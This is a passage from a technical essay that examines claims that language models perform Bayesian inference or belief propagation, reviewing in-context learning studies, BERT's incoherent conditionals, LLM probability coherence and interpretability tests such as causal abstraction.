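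The identity holds for any predictor, so it can't show that a model's average is close to the Bayesian answer. A model that always gives heads a probability of 0.99 has $J=0$ and is badly wrong about a fair coin. The claim in the title therefore depends on the measurements. After 256 examples with two possible symbols, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction relative to a Bayesian reference. With four symbols, they lost 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (These figures mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions, to rule out very small probabilities.)

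But after so many examples, any sensible method gives nearly the Bayesian answer. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge this and also compared the models with simple frequency counts on shorter prompts. After four examples with two symbols, the smaller model's average prediction was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian reference and about 0.145 bits from the raw frequencies. Raw frequencies are a weak comparison because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. The models were about as close to the reference as to a rule that adds one to every count, which is Bayesian with a uniform prior. So the models smooth their estimates as a Bayesian would, but the comparison doesn't identify a particular prior. With four symbols instead of two, the gap from the reference after four examples was about ten times larger, at 0.116 bits.

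Chlon and colleagues ran other experiments to find the source of the order effects. When they changed the position numbers in the smaller model so that each example seemed to start from the same place, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, though the predictions became slightly worse. They also trained small transformers from scratch and found that order had no effect without positional encodings. But they had designed the final step of these networks to ignore order when there was no encoding, which largely guaranteed this result.

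They also copied a small part of the activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt with different counts of zeros and ones. At one layer, this moved the second prompt's prediction about 88% of the way to the first's, while copying random directions did not move it closer. This is good evidence that the model uses the counts it has stored, but a method that simply reported frequencies would use them too.

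Order effects increased loss by different amounts in different tests. Averaging over 16 orders of the examples in a prompt reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only 0.0023 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). When the prompt contained passages of evidence for a factual question, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for the same family of models and by 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

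These results are compatible with those of Falck and colleagues. A loss of 0.02 bits is tiny for one prediction, but over a continuation of 100 tosses it would add up to 2 bits. A model can therefore predict the next toss well and still generate long sequences that don't look like tosses of one coin. This problem matters more for simulating a drug trial than for forecasting the next outcome.

### Where learning departs from the training distribution

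In both studies, the researchers had to choose a prior for the comparison, because nobody knows which prior a language model's training data implies. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by training transformers on tasks they generated themselves. Each task was a list of eight weights. The prompt contained up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs computed from those weights, and the network had to predict each output.

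They trained the network on a fixed number of different tasks, $M$, and compared it with two Bayesian predictors. One gives probability only to those $M$ tasks, which makes it the best possible predictor on the training distribution. The other allows any weights drawn from a bell curve, and it gives the same answer as ridge regression, a standard method.

An example with a single weight shows how much the two predictions can differ. Suppose the only training tasks have weights of 1 and −1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and an input of 1 has produced an output of 0.5. The predictor whose prior includes only those two weights assigns nearly all its probability to a weight of 1. For another input of 1, it predicts 0.96, while ridge regression predicts 0.4.

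With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor that knows the tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, becoming much better at new tasks and slightly worse than optimal on the ones it had trained on. The effect of training on more examples of each task also changed, at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more examples moved the transformer towards the predictor that knows the tasks, and above it, towards ridge regression. Aswadi and colleagues later reproduced this kind of shift.

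Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference on the training distribution can't fully explain in-context learning. Their result contradicts the main assumption of Xie and colleagues, that the model fits that distribution exactly. But when the number of training tasks is above a threshold, the network's behavior still resembles Bayesian inference, with a broader and more useful prior than its data justified. Deeper and wider networks needed more tasks to switch to this prior, while networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights needed fewer. This suggests that the effective prior comes from the network and its training as well as from the data.

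A Bayesian description can still be useful. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models help us understand systems that only approximate them, partly because the deviations are informative, as they were here. But if we choose the prior after seeing the behaviour, it is much harder to show that a language model isn't Bayesian.

### The BERT episode

Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Unlike a next-token predictor's probabilities, theirs aren't automatically coherent. In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (February 2019), Wang and Cho claimed to show that BERT is a Markov random field, an undirected graphical model. Like Coppola's, their claim equated an existing network with a standard probabilistic model.

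They made every position in a sentence a variable and connected each one to all the others. BERT gives each token $x_t$ a score $s_t$ that depends on the rest of the sentence, $X_{\setminus t}$. Wang and Cho defined the probability of the sentence as

$$p(X)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_t s_t(x_t\mid X_{\setminus t})\Big).$$

This is a valid Markov random field. They then stated that the distribution of one token given the others is the softmax of that token's own score, which is BERT's prediction for a hidden word. If so, repeatedly hiding one word and redrawing it from BERT's prediction would be Gibbs sampling, and would draw sentences from $p(X)$.

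The second step is wrong. Each token is also an input to the scores of all the other tokens, so changing it changes every term in the sum. The correct distribution for a hidden token depends on all these terms, but BERT's prediction includes only one.

Suppose a masked model fills in a colour, "Brown" or "White", and an animal, "cats" or "dogs". When the animal is hidden, the model gives "cats" a probability of 0.8 after "Brown" and 0.5 after "White". When the colour is hidden, it gives "Brown" a probability of 0.5 before either animal. No joint distribution fits all four predictions, because the first two imply that colour and animal are related and the last two imply that they are independent.

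We can still build Wang and Cho's random field from these predictions. If we use log-probabilities as the scores, a variant that *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes, each pair's probability is proportional to the product of the two predictions. "Brown cats" gets 0.4, "Brown dogs" 0.1, and the two "White" pairs 0.25 each. The probability of "Brown" given "cats" is then 0.4/0.65, or 0.615, but the model predicts 0.5. If we instead alternate between drawing the colour and the animal from the model's predictions, the distribution depends on which we draw last. "Brown cats" appears 40% of the time if we stop after drawing the animal and 32.5% if we stop after drawing the colour.

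Chandel, Joseph and Ranganath, colleagues at New York University, pointed out the error. Cho explained it and took all the blame in a blog post, *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF*. He noted that BERT's predictions are still valid conditional distributions, although there may be no joint distribution consistent with them. The abstract that Wang and Cho published in the June 2019 workshop proceedings nevertheless contains the original claim.

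The sampling method had produced passable sentences in practice. People rated the fluency of sentences from the two sizes of BERT at 2.37 and 2.65 on average on a four-point scale, compared with 2.80 for an early GPT model. In a June 2021 update to his post, Cho credited Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick with a correct version. They use BERT's predictions only to propose changes, and accept or reject each one so that the samples come from the random field.

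The mistake could come to light because a Markov random field, unlike Coppola's $G(W)$, has a definition that doesn't depend on the network.

### How inconsistent are masked models?

The cause is that masked models make more predictions than one distribution can accommodate. For sentences of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, a joint distribution has $V^L-1$ free numbers. A next-token predictor specifies exactly that many. A masked model that fills in one word at a time specifies $L(V^L-V^{L-1})$. In the example with two words, that makes four numbers where only three can vary freely, so they have to satisfy one condition:

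$$\frac{P(\text{cats}\mid\text{Brown})}{P(\text{dogs}\mid\text{Brown})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{Brown}\mid\text{dogs})}{P(\text{White}\mid\text{dogs})}=\frac{P(\text{Brown}\mid\text{cats})}{P(\text{White}\mid\text{cats})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{cats}\mid\text{White})}{P(\text{dogs}\mid\text{White})}.$$

In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 1. Training could in principle make such conditions hold, but the architecture does not enforce them.

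Young and colleagues tested this condition on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 7,431 sets of word pairs placed in real sentences. They calculated one of the probabilities from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's value. The two differed by a factor of about 2.3 for the smaller version of RoBERTa and 2.2 for the larger. They also tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that fills in longer gaps. On MMLU, it gave different answers to the same question 14% of the time on average when the question was masked in two different ways.

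*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) proposes describing BERT as a dependency network, a type of graphical model whose conditional distributions don't have to fit a single joint distribution. Researchers can also look for the joint distribution whose conditionals come closest to a masked model's predictions. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) reports that this distribution's predictions are occasionally better than the masked model's own, so at least some of the inconsistency seems to be error.

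### The probabilities that models state

Chat models can also give probabilities in words. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events involving weather and politics. They asked separately about each event and about combinations of the two, then checked whether the answers satisfied identities such as

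$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0.$$

The answers often violated the identities, in the same pattern as people's answers. The errors were larger for identities with more positive terms than negative ones. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian Sampler, originally a theory of human judgment, as the explanation. It assumes that someone who judges an event draws a few mental samples and combines them with a prior centred on 0.5. Suppose the underlying beliefs are 0.2 for $A$, 0.3 for $B$ without $A$, and 0.5 for either, which is coherent. With ten samples and a uniform prior, the average answers are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.5, so the identity is 0.083 instead of zero. Together the answers break the rules of probability, even though each is a sensible Bayesian estimate. So even if this explanation is right, the stated answers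 don't come from a single coherent distribution. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise distorts the samples, fits the same pattern.

More recent models avoid some of these errors. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never did so in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The same models' estimates should also have moved steadily in one direction as a condition grew stronger, but between 28% and 33% of the comparisons went the wrong way.

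The results also depend on how researchers get probabilities from a model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities for the first token of its answer, and by 0.122 when the model stated a number. For Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for decisions directly, it was off by 0.064. The same Qwen weights therefore yield two different sets of apparent beliefs, and it isn't obvious which set a claim about "the model's probabilities" should refer to.

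Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a rule closer to belief propagation, the law of total probability:

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.3, and wet grass a probability of 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. Its probability of wet grass should then be 0.41. If it answers 0.5 when asked directly, the gap is 0.36 in log-odds. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so that no answer could influence another. The model had to infer the hidden variable $z$ from records. This variable could be, for example, whether a source was careful or which of three faults a machine had.

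He also asked some questions in three wordings. This separates gaps that vary with the wording from gaps that persist across wordings and that repeated questioning wouldn't remove. The figures below are in log-odds.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
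| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to large errors and comes from a subset of the questions. It was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. The average gap was less than 2 percentage points for the two most coherent models. The averages come from only 90 items, which is too few to rank models with similar gaps.

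Coherence didn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 log-odds on average, about four times its average gap. Still, larger gaps went with larger errors within every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, so incoherence was a useful warning of error. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than the sums implied and Gemini's lower, so a single bias shared by all language models can't explain these differences.

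Every model's average gap was at most 0.055 on the artificial items that stated all the numbers. The gaps grew when models had to turn phrases such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The models generated hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer, so even coherent answers don't show that a single forward pass performs the inference. More reasoning didn't reliably help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while Gemini, GLM and Grok used 4,400 to 7,200.

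## What would the equivalence add to interpretability?

We can't tell from a network's nearly coherent answers what computation produced them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the network's weights and activations. A proof that a trained transformer runs belief propagation on a known graph would help them a great deal, because they could then predict what happens when one belief changes. Coppola's $G(W)$ doesn't help in this way, because its variables are token positions with no stated meaning.

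### Variables, potentials and predictions

Suppose a researcher knows the factor tables (potentials) for the garden example and which activations hold a model's beliefs about the rain and the sprinkler. In a text that mentions wet grass, the belief in rain should be 0.457. If she sets the probability that the sprinkler ran to 1, the belief in rain should fall to 0.236. If she sets it to 0, the belief in rain should rise to 0.818. In a text that doesn't mention the grass, the belief in rain should stay at 0.2 after either change, because the graph has no arrow between rain and the sprinkler.

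She could also use the tables to make predictions. If she lowered the probability of wet grass after the sprinkler alone from 0.8 to 0.4, the posterior for rain given wet grass should rise from 0.457 to 0.599. Any of these numbers could be wrong, and an error would show where the description fails.

Before a value of 0.457 at the seventh token in $G(W)$ can be read as a belief, someone still has to find the proposition it concerns, which is the hard part of interpretability. Changing the value can't test the description, because BP on $G(W)$ performs the same arithmetic as the transformer, so both would respond to the change in the same way.

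Training a language model fits its next-token probabilities, and Coppola describes the scores behind those probabilities as "pattern-matched, not computed". So even on his account, the quantities that training fits are not beliefs in $G(W)$. Nothing therefore requires the factors of $G(W)$ to explain the text, although he writes that training recovers the factor potentials that best explain the data.

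Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs do have nodes that researchers can label. They trace how features inside a model contributed to its output on one prompt. They aren't probabilistic models, and the size of a contribution on one prompt is less informative than a potential. In the earlier two-variable example, evidence of 1.386 in log-odds about one variable adds 0.619 to the log-odds of the other, and an accurate trace of that case would show 0.619. Doubling the evidence adds 0.947 in total rather than 1.238, but we need the factor table to calculate that.

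### Coppola's predictions about trained weights

Coppola does make some predictions that could fail. He proposes his construction as a "target circuit", a specific structure for interpretability researchers to look for in transformers that reason over a structured knowledge base. He expects three things:

- The query and key matrices of a head compare a single entry of the two tokens' vectors.
- The value matrix copies one entry of the source token into a different entry of the receiving token. All its other entries are zero, so its only non-zero number lies off the diagonal.
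- The FFN adds log-odds.

For example, if a token has the entries (5, 7, 0.8), the first kind of matrix might keep only the 7, giving (0, 7, 0). The second might move the 0.8 to the front, giving (0.8, 0, 0).

His precedent is the discovery in trained transformers of induction heads, a two-layer circuit that carries out a specific algorithm. But he doesn't report looking for his own circuit in the networks he trained. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared trained networks with exact belief propagation on trees, but they didn't test these predictions either.

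The predictions need some repair before anyone can test them, because whether a matrix has "a single entry" depends on the coordinates. If we ignore normalisation, we can rotate the residual stream and adjust every weight matrix to match without changing the transformer's outputs. After a rotation of 45 degrees in the plane of two entries, a matrix with a single 1 on its diagonal has four entries of 0.5, and a matrix with a single 1 off the diagonal has −0.5 and 0.5 on the diagonal. A better prediction would use properties that rotation doesn't change. Both matrices still have rank one, so each reads a single direction, and the value matrix still writes in a direction that it doesn't read.

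Even then, the prediction about queries and keys conflicts with the lookup role Coppola gives to attention. Like his matching rule, a head of rank one without bias terms gives the most weight to the largest key number for every positive query and to the smallest for every negative one. It can therefore single out only two tokens in a given text, while a lookup must be able to reach any of them. The working lookup described earlier compares two numbers and has rank two, so a trained network that finds the right neighbours should violate the prediction.

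The prediction about the FFN is easier to test. If the FFN adds log-odds, raising the first belief from 0.1 to 0.9 should add 4.39 to the output's log-odds, whatever the second belief is. If it multiplies the two probabilities instead, the same change adds 2.28 when the second belief is 0.1 and 3.76 when it is 0.9. But in the version of BP that works, attention does the adding and the FFN applies a curve that levels off, so a network could run BP and fail this test too. Coppola's predictions concern his particular construction, so testing for BP itself requires examining how the activations behave.

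### Changing one premise

Causal abstraction tests whether a network works like a simple algorithm. The basic step is to make the same change in both and compare the results. *Causal Abstraction (2023)* proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

In the Jack and Jill example, suppose that they date exactly when each likes the other, and that these two premises are independent. The algorithm stores a probability for each premise and multiplies them. A base text gives the premises probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, and a source text gives them 0.3 and 0.9. We run the network on both texts, then copy the activations that supposedly hold the first premise's probability from the source run into the base run, and let the computation continue. If the network works like the algorithm,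 it should now multiply 0.3 by 0.4 and give a date a probability of 0.12. The table shows this prediction and the others, along with those of Coppola's rule.

| Run | Premises | Multiply | Add log-odds |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Base text | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.727 |
| Source text | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.794 |
| Base, first premise replaced | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.222 |
| Base, second premise replaced | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.973 |

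The first two rows distinguish the two rules, but they can't show that the network stores the premises separately. A network that had memorised an answer for each text would also return 0.32 and 0.27, but there would be no reason to expect it to return 0.12 or 0.72 after a swap.

Studies of this kind usually count a swap as successful if the network's most likely output matches the algorithm's. That test is too coarse for a claim about belief propagation. In the third row, both rules make "no date" the likelier answer, so the comparison has to use the probabilities.

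The network may also not store each premise in its own neuron. Suppose one neuron holds the sum of the two probabilities and another holds the first minus the second. The base text gives (1.2, 0.4) and the source gives (1.2, −0.6). Copying the first neuron from the source changes nothing, and copying the second turns the base into the source, so neither swap produces 0.12. But half the sum of the two neurons is the first premise's probability, and half their difference is the second's. If we convert to these probabilities, replace 0.8 with 0.3 and convert back, the neurons hold (0.7, −0.1) and the network returns 0.12.

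Researchers call this conversion an alignment map. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that swaps in the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

### When the map does the work

The choice of map can decide the result, because an unrestricted map can in effect contain the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild conditions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network. The main conditions are that the network performs the task, that different inputs produce different vectors at every layer, and that each possible output can be reached from some vector at every layer.

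In their experiments, powerful maps matched even untrained models to an algorithm for the task about Juana and Kristi. But the match failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training examples. A claim about BP should therefore have to hold on graphs and tables that weren't used to fit the map.

Restricting the map to linear functions helped, because the match then depended on what the network had learned. But the linear match was sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

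Networks also may not store everything linearly. When *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* appeared in 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to use a non-linear representation of a causal variable, but a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences did use one. Belief propagation raises a simple version of this problem, because log-odds are not a linear function of probability. Even if a network stores exactly the right log-odds, a linear map from them to probabilities will fit badly. A reasonable compromise is to choose one scale in advance and allow only linear maps to it.

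A successful probe is weaker evidence that a network uses some information than a successful swap, because probing doesn't change the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", with an added neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so a probe can read gender from it perfectly, but deleting it doesn't change the model's output. Similarly, the fractal of beliefs that Shai and colleagues decoded shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

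The useless neuron can also make a swap appear to work. Suppose it holds −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", while a separate direction, which does control the verb, holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then (−2, −1), and "the woman" is (2, −1). An alignment map can define a new feature as the diagonal between these two directions. Copying that feature from "the woman" to "the man" adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1), so the model writes "are" after "the man". The second direction produced this whole effect, and the gender neuron supplied only the difference between the two texts, but the swap makes it look as if gender determines whether the verb is plural.

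Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found examples in language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Using only linear maps therefore isn't enough to prevent the problem. In the garden example, a researcher could combine a direction that merely correlates with rain with one that changes the answer about the grass, and mistake the combination for the model's belief in rain.

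*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning (2026)* points out that agreement between the network and the algorithm also doesn't determine which part of the network represents each variable. A stricter standard, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own non-overlapping block of the network. This matters more for BP than for most algorithms, because the message from $A$ to $B$ is separate from the message from $B$ to $A$. If one block held both, we couldn't check whether the network excludes $A$'s own evidence from the message back to $A$.

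### Describing vectors by words and roles

A 2026 study by researchers at Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft tested a different structural description by substituting it for part of a network. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how language models distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Adding together one vector per word would give both sentences the same total. They proposed that the models combine each word with its role, such as subject or object, and add up the pairs:

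$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b.$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for the word, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ convert the total to the network's coordinates. For example, suppose "cats" is 2, "dogs" is 5, the subject role is (1, 0), and the object role is (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 5) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 2).

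They fitted this formula to the vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model, as it worked on arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and three kinds of grammatical rewriting. Then they replaced the model's vectors at every token of the variable part of the prompt, in all 25 layers, with vectors from the formula and let the model continue. With roles suited to each task, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

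Some versions of this test failed. A scheme that ignored order did worse on every task. In smaller networks trained to manipulate lists of letters, a scheme with 729 roles based on a letter's neighbours did worse than one with only 21 roles based on its position. So the formula's success doesn't come simply from having many adjustable numbers.

Replacing everything at once still doesn't show that the model uses the separate parts, so McCoy and colleagues edited individual pairs. Given $-2+3\times-4$, they subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in its role and added the one for 8. A successful edit would change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists by changing only its role, and such edits worked 98% of the time. The average success rate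 over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

They also fitted the formula with some combinations of word and role left out, then tested it on those combinations. On every task except arithmetic, it scored well above a baseline that assumes no systematic way of combining words with roles. The formula uses only words and roles, so the model could have failed when its own vectors were replaced. Replacing a transformer with BP on $G(W)$ is not a similar test, because both perform the same computation.

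The study is limited because the researchers had to propose the roles themselves and the tasks used artificial sentences and problems with a known form. A richer set of roles can also fit a network that uses a simpler one, so a good fit doesn't identify exactly which roles the network has. The formula describes the vectors but doesn't explain how attention and the FFN produce them. It also involves no probabilities, so it isn't evidence for belief propagation, but the study's combination of substitution, partial edits and unseen cases would suit a test of belief propagation well.

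The study's earlier experiments also illustrate the problem with probes. A separately trained network reconstructed whole sentences from a language model's vector for the final full stop. McCoy and colleagues point out that this didn't show that the language model itself used the information, so they then replaced the vectors and let the model produce the answer.

### A test for belief propagation

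The same approach could work for a transformer trained on small random trees of yes-or-no variables. Each prompt would list the links, the factor tables and the evidence, with the variables' labels shuffled so that the network can't rely on fixed positions. The network would have to return every variable's marginal. It would be worth training one version with sigmoid FFNs and one with ReLU, because Coppola's claim that the network must contain the quantities of BP covers only the sigmoid version.

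Once the network is accurate, the test has four steps:

1. Fit a linear map from the activations to the log-odds of BP's messages, with a separate block for each message. Use only some of the graphs, and fit the map to the messages' values, without training it on the effects of swaps.
2. Freeze the map. On new trees with new tables, overwrite one message and compare all the resulting marginals with those that BP gives after the same change.
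3. Check that a message doesn't return to its sender.
4. Repeat the procedure on an untrained network, and on the trained one with the message values shuffled. If either passes, the map is doing the work.

Fitting the map without reference to swaps protects against parasite features. In the example with the extra neuron, a map trained only to decode gender could use that neuron alone. Changing the neuron would then have no effect on the verb, and the test would correctly reject the feature. Distributed alignment search lacks this protection because it searches for directions that make the swaps succeed.

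The third step is the most specific to belief propagation. For example, a chain $A$–$B$–$C$ might have no evidence, a belief of 0.5 at every variable, and two links with the coupling from the two-variable example ($\tanh J=0.5$) but no bias of their own. If we overwrite the message from $A$ to $B$ with log-odds of 1.386, BP predicts that $B$ will rise to 0.8 and $C$ to 0.65, while $A$ stays at 0.5. If the network instead passes on whole beliefs, as in Coppola's construction, $B$'s new belief will travel back and raise $A$ above 0.5.

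A network that computed the marginals another way, such as by adding up the probabilities of whole configurations, could match BP's answers on every ordinary prompt. But it would probably fail the second step, because it would have no separate message from $A$ to $B$ to overwrite.

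## Would it explain why transformers work or why they hallucinate?

If a trained network passed all of these tests, we would know how it computes its answers on small trees. Coppola claims to explain far more. He writes that why transformers work is not well understood, and that his theorem gives a precise answer. He also offers an explanation of why language models hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods) and why making them larger can't stop it.

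"Why do transformers work?" is at least four questions:

- Why do trained transformers do better than untrained ones?
- Why do they do better than other architectures?
- Why does training find good weights?
- Why does performance improve with scale?

### Testing the equivalence on each question

The theorem about $G(W)$ covers random weights as well as trained ones, so it can't explain why trained transformers predict text better than untrained ones. A sigmoid transformer runs belief propagation, in Coppola's sense, both before and after training, but before training it predicts text about as badly as a uniform guess.

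The comparison with other architectures has the same problem. Pearl computed with belief networks in 1986 and Neal trained sigmoid versions in 1992, but Bayesian networks have never matched transformers at predicting text. The theorem also depends on the sigmoid, which the most successful transformers don't use. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, notes that modern variants use SwiGLU, a function whose outputs can be negative. If transformers worked because they add log-odds through a sigmoid, replacing the sigmoid with SwiGLU should have made them perform worse.

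Better explanations rely on a feature that transformers have and their rivals lack. Joshi emphasises hardware. Attention consists of large, dense matrix multiplications, which modern chips do very efficiently. Networks that pass messages along the edges of a sparse graph have to gather and scatter data, and are far slower to train.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) emphasise parallelism in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. One of their examples is deciding whether a graph is connected from a list of its edges. A fairly narrow transformer can do this with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes). A graph neural network of similar width passes messages only along the graph's edges, and the number of layers it needs can grow almost as fast as the fourth root of the number of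 edges. The transformer has the advantage because it can connect any two positions and choose new connections in every layer. Belief propagation can do neither because its messages follow the edges of one fixed graph. A transformer that kept strictly to belief propagation would therefore lose one of its best-supported advantages.

The third question is about training, and a theorem about what a network computes with given weights doesn't explain how training finds those weights. Besides his experiments on two-variable factor graphs, Coppola trained transformers with about 4,000 parameters to predict single steps of five simple Turing machines, such as one that adds 1 to a binary number. They reached perfect accuracy on all five machines within four passes through the data. But a single step of such a machine is a lookup in a small table, so these results explain little about why training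 succeeds on language.

Success also depends on the training data, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity: But Only with the Right Data* (2025). An equivalence that holds for any data can't explain this. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers that learned efficient parallel solutions, but they say a theory of how training finds such solutions is still an open problem.

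The predictions about scale that follow from Coppola's construction don't look right. He argues that two attention heads per layer are always enough and that only depth has to grow as the reasoning gets harder. On a tree, extra depth stops helping once the number of layers reaches the length of the longest path. The account gives no reason why wider models with many more heads should be better, and it doesn't predict how quickly the loss should fall with more parameters, data or computing power.

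### What learned belief propagation could explain

The objection about random weights would disappear if researchers showed that a particular trained network runs BP on a graph specified beforehand, and that the same network did not do so before training. This would explain why the network gives good posteriors on data that suit BP, such as the trees of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, chains of hidden states, and graphs whose loops are long or weak.

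It would also explain some mistakes, such as BP's overconfidence on the triangle of variables that must all be equal. A network with the same overconfidence on the same graphs would be hard to explain in any other way. (Training on correct answers would push the network away from these mistakes, so they might appear only on graphs unlike those it was trained on.)

For language models, someone would first have to show that the relevant propositions form a graph of this kind. That is plausible for a puzzle about rain and sprinklers, but it's much less clear what the variables and factor tables would be when a model corrects a spelling or continues a poem.

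### Do $k$ steps of inference need $k$ layers?

Coppola writes that a chain of reasoning with $k$ hops requires $k$ transformer layers. This is one of his clearest predictions, and Sanford and colleagues have a directly relevant result.

Their task is a chain of lookups in a string such as "baebcabebdea". The last letter is "a", and the previous "a" was followed by "b", so one lookup gives "b". Before that "b", the most recent "b" was followed by "c", so two lookups give "c". Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, so $k$ lookups seem to require $k$ steps.

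They prove that a transformer with one head per layer and a fixed width needs only $\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+2$ layers to complete $k$ successive lookups. Two layers are enough for every position to find the result of one lookup. In the next layer, each position attends to the place it found and reads the result stored there, which completes two lookups. Each further layer doubles the number again, to four and then eight.

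| Lookups | Layers by Coppola's rule | Layers in the construction of Sanford and colleagues |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 16 | 16 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 12 |

Sanford and colleagues found that transformers also learned the shortcut through training. They trained networks with 500,000 to 5 million parameters on strings of 100 letters. Networks with four layers did well on up to 4 lookups, those with five layers on up to 8, and those with six on up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results that doubling requires.

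Doubling works for probabilities on a chain as well as for lookups. Summing out the variable between two neighbouring links merges them into one. If each link has the strength from the earlier example, $\tanh J=0.5$ with no bias, the merged link has $\tanh J=0.25$. Merging 16 links in pairs leaves 8, then 4, then 2, then 1, so four rounds of merging give the exact relation between the two ends, while BP would take 16 rounds. Coppola's rule therefore gives the right number of rounds for BP on a chain, but overstates the number of layers the inference needs.

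If a widely believed conjecture about parallel computing holds, the number of layers a reasonably narrow transformer needs to do the $k$ lookups still grows at least as fast as $\log k$.

The rule also covers only a single forward pass, while current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Each written token becomes input to the next pass, so the number of steps can exceed the number of layers. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can complete the $k$ lookups by writing a number of intermediate tokens proportional to $k$, and that it needs at least $k$ of them unless the layer is very wide. Sixteen lookups therefore take six layers with no intermediate tokens, or one layer with at least sixteen intermediate tokens. Sanford and colleagues leave open how this trade-off works for deeper models that also write out their reasoning.

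### What other equivalences have yielded

Coppola's is not the first claim that neural networks are equivalent to something more familiar. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, leads to a model of the form

$$y(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b,\qquad K(x,x')=\int\nabla_w y(x)\cdot\nabla_w y(x')\,dt.$$

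A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. Here two inputs are similar if, summed over training, changing the weights affects the model's outputs for both in the same way. The result is exact when the training steps are infinitely small, and it holds for any architecture.

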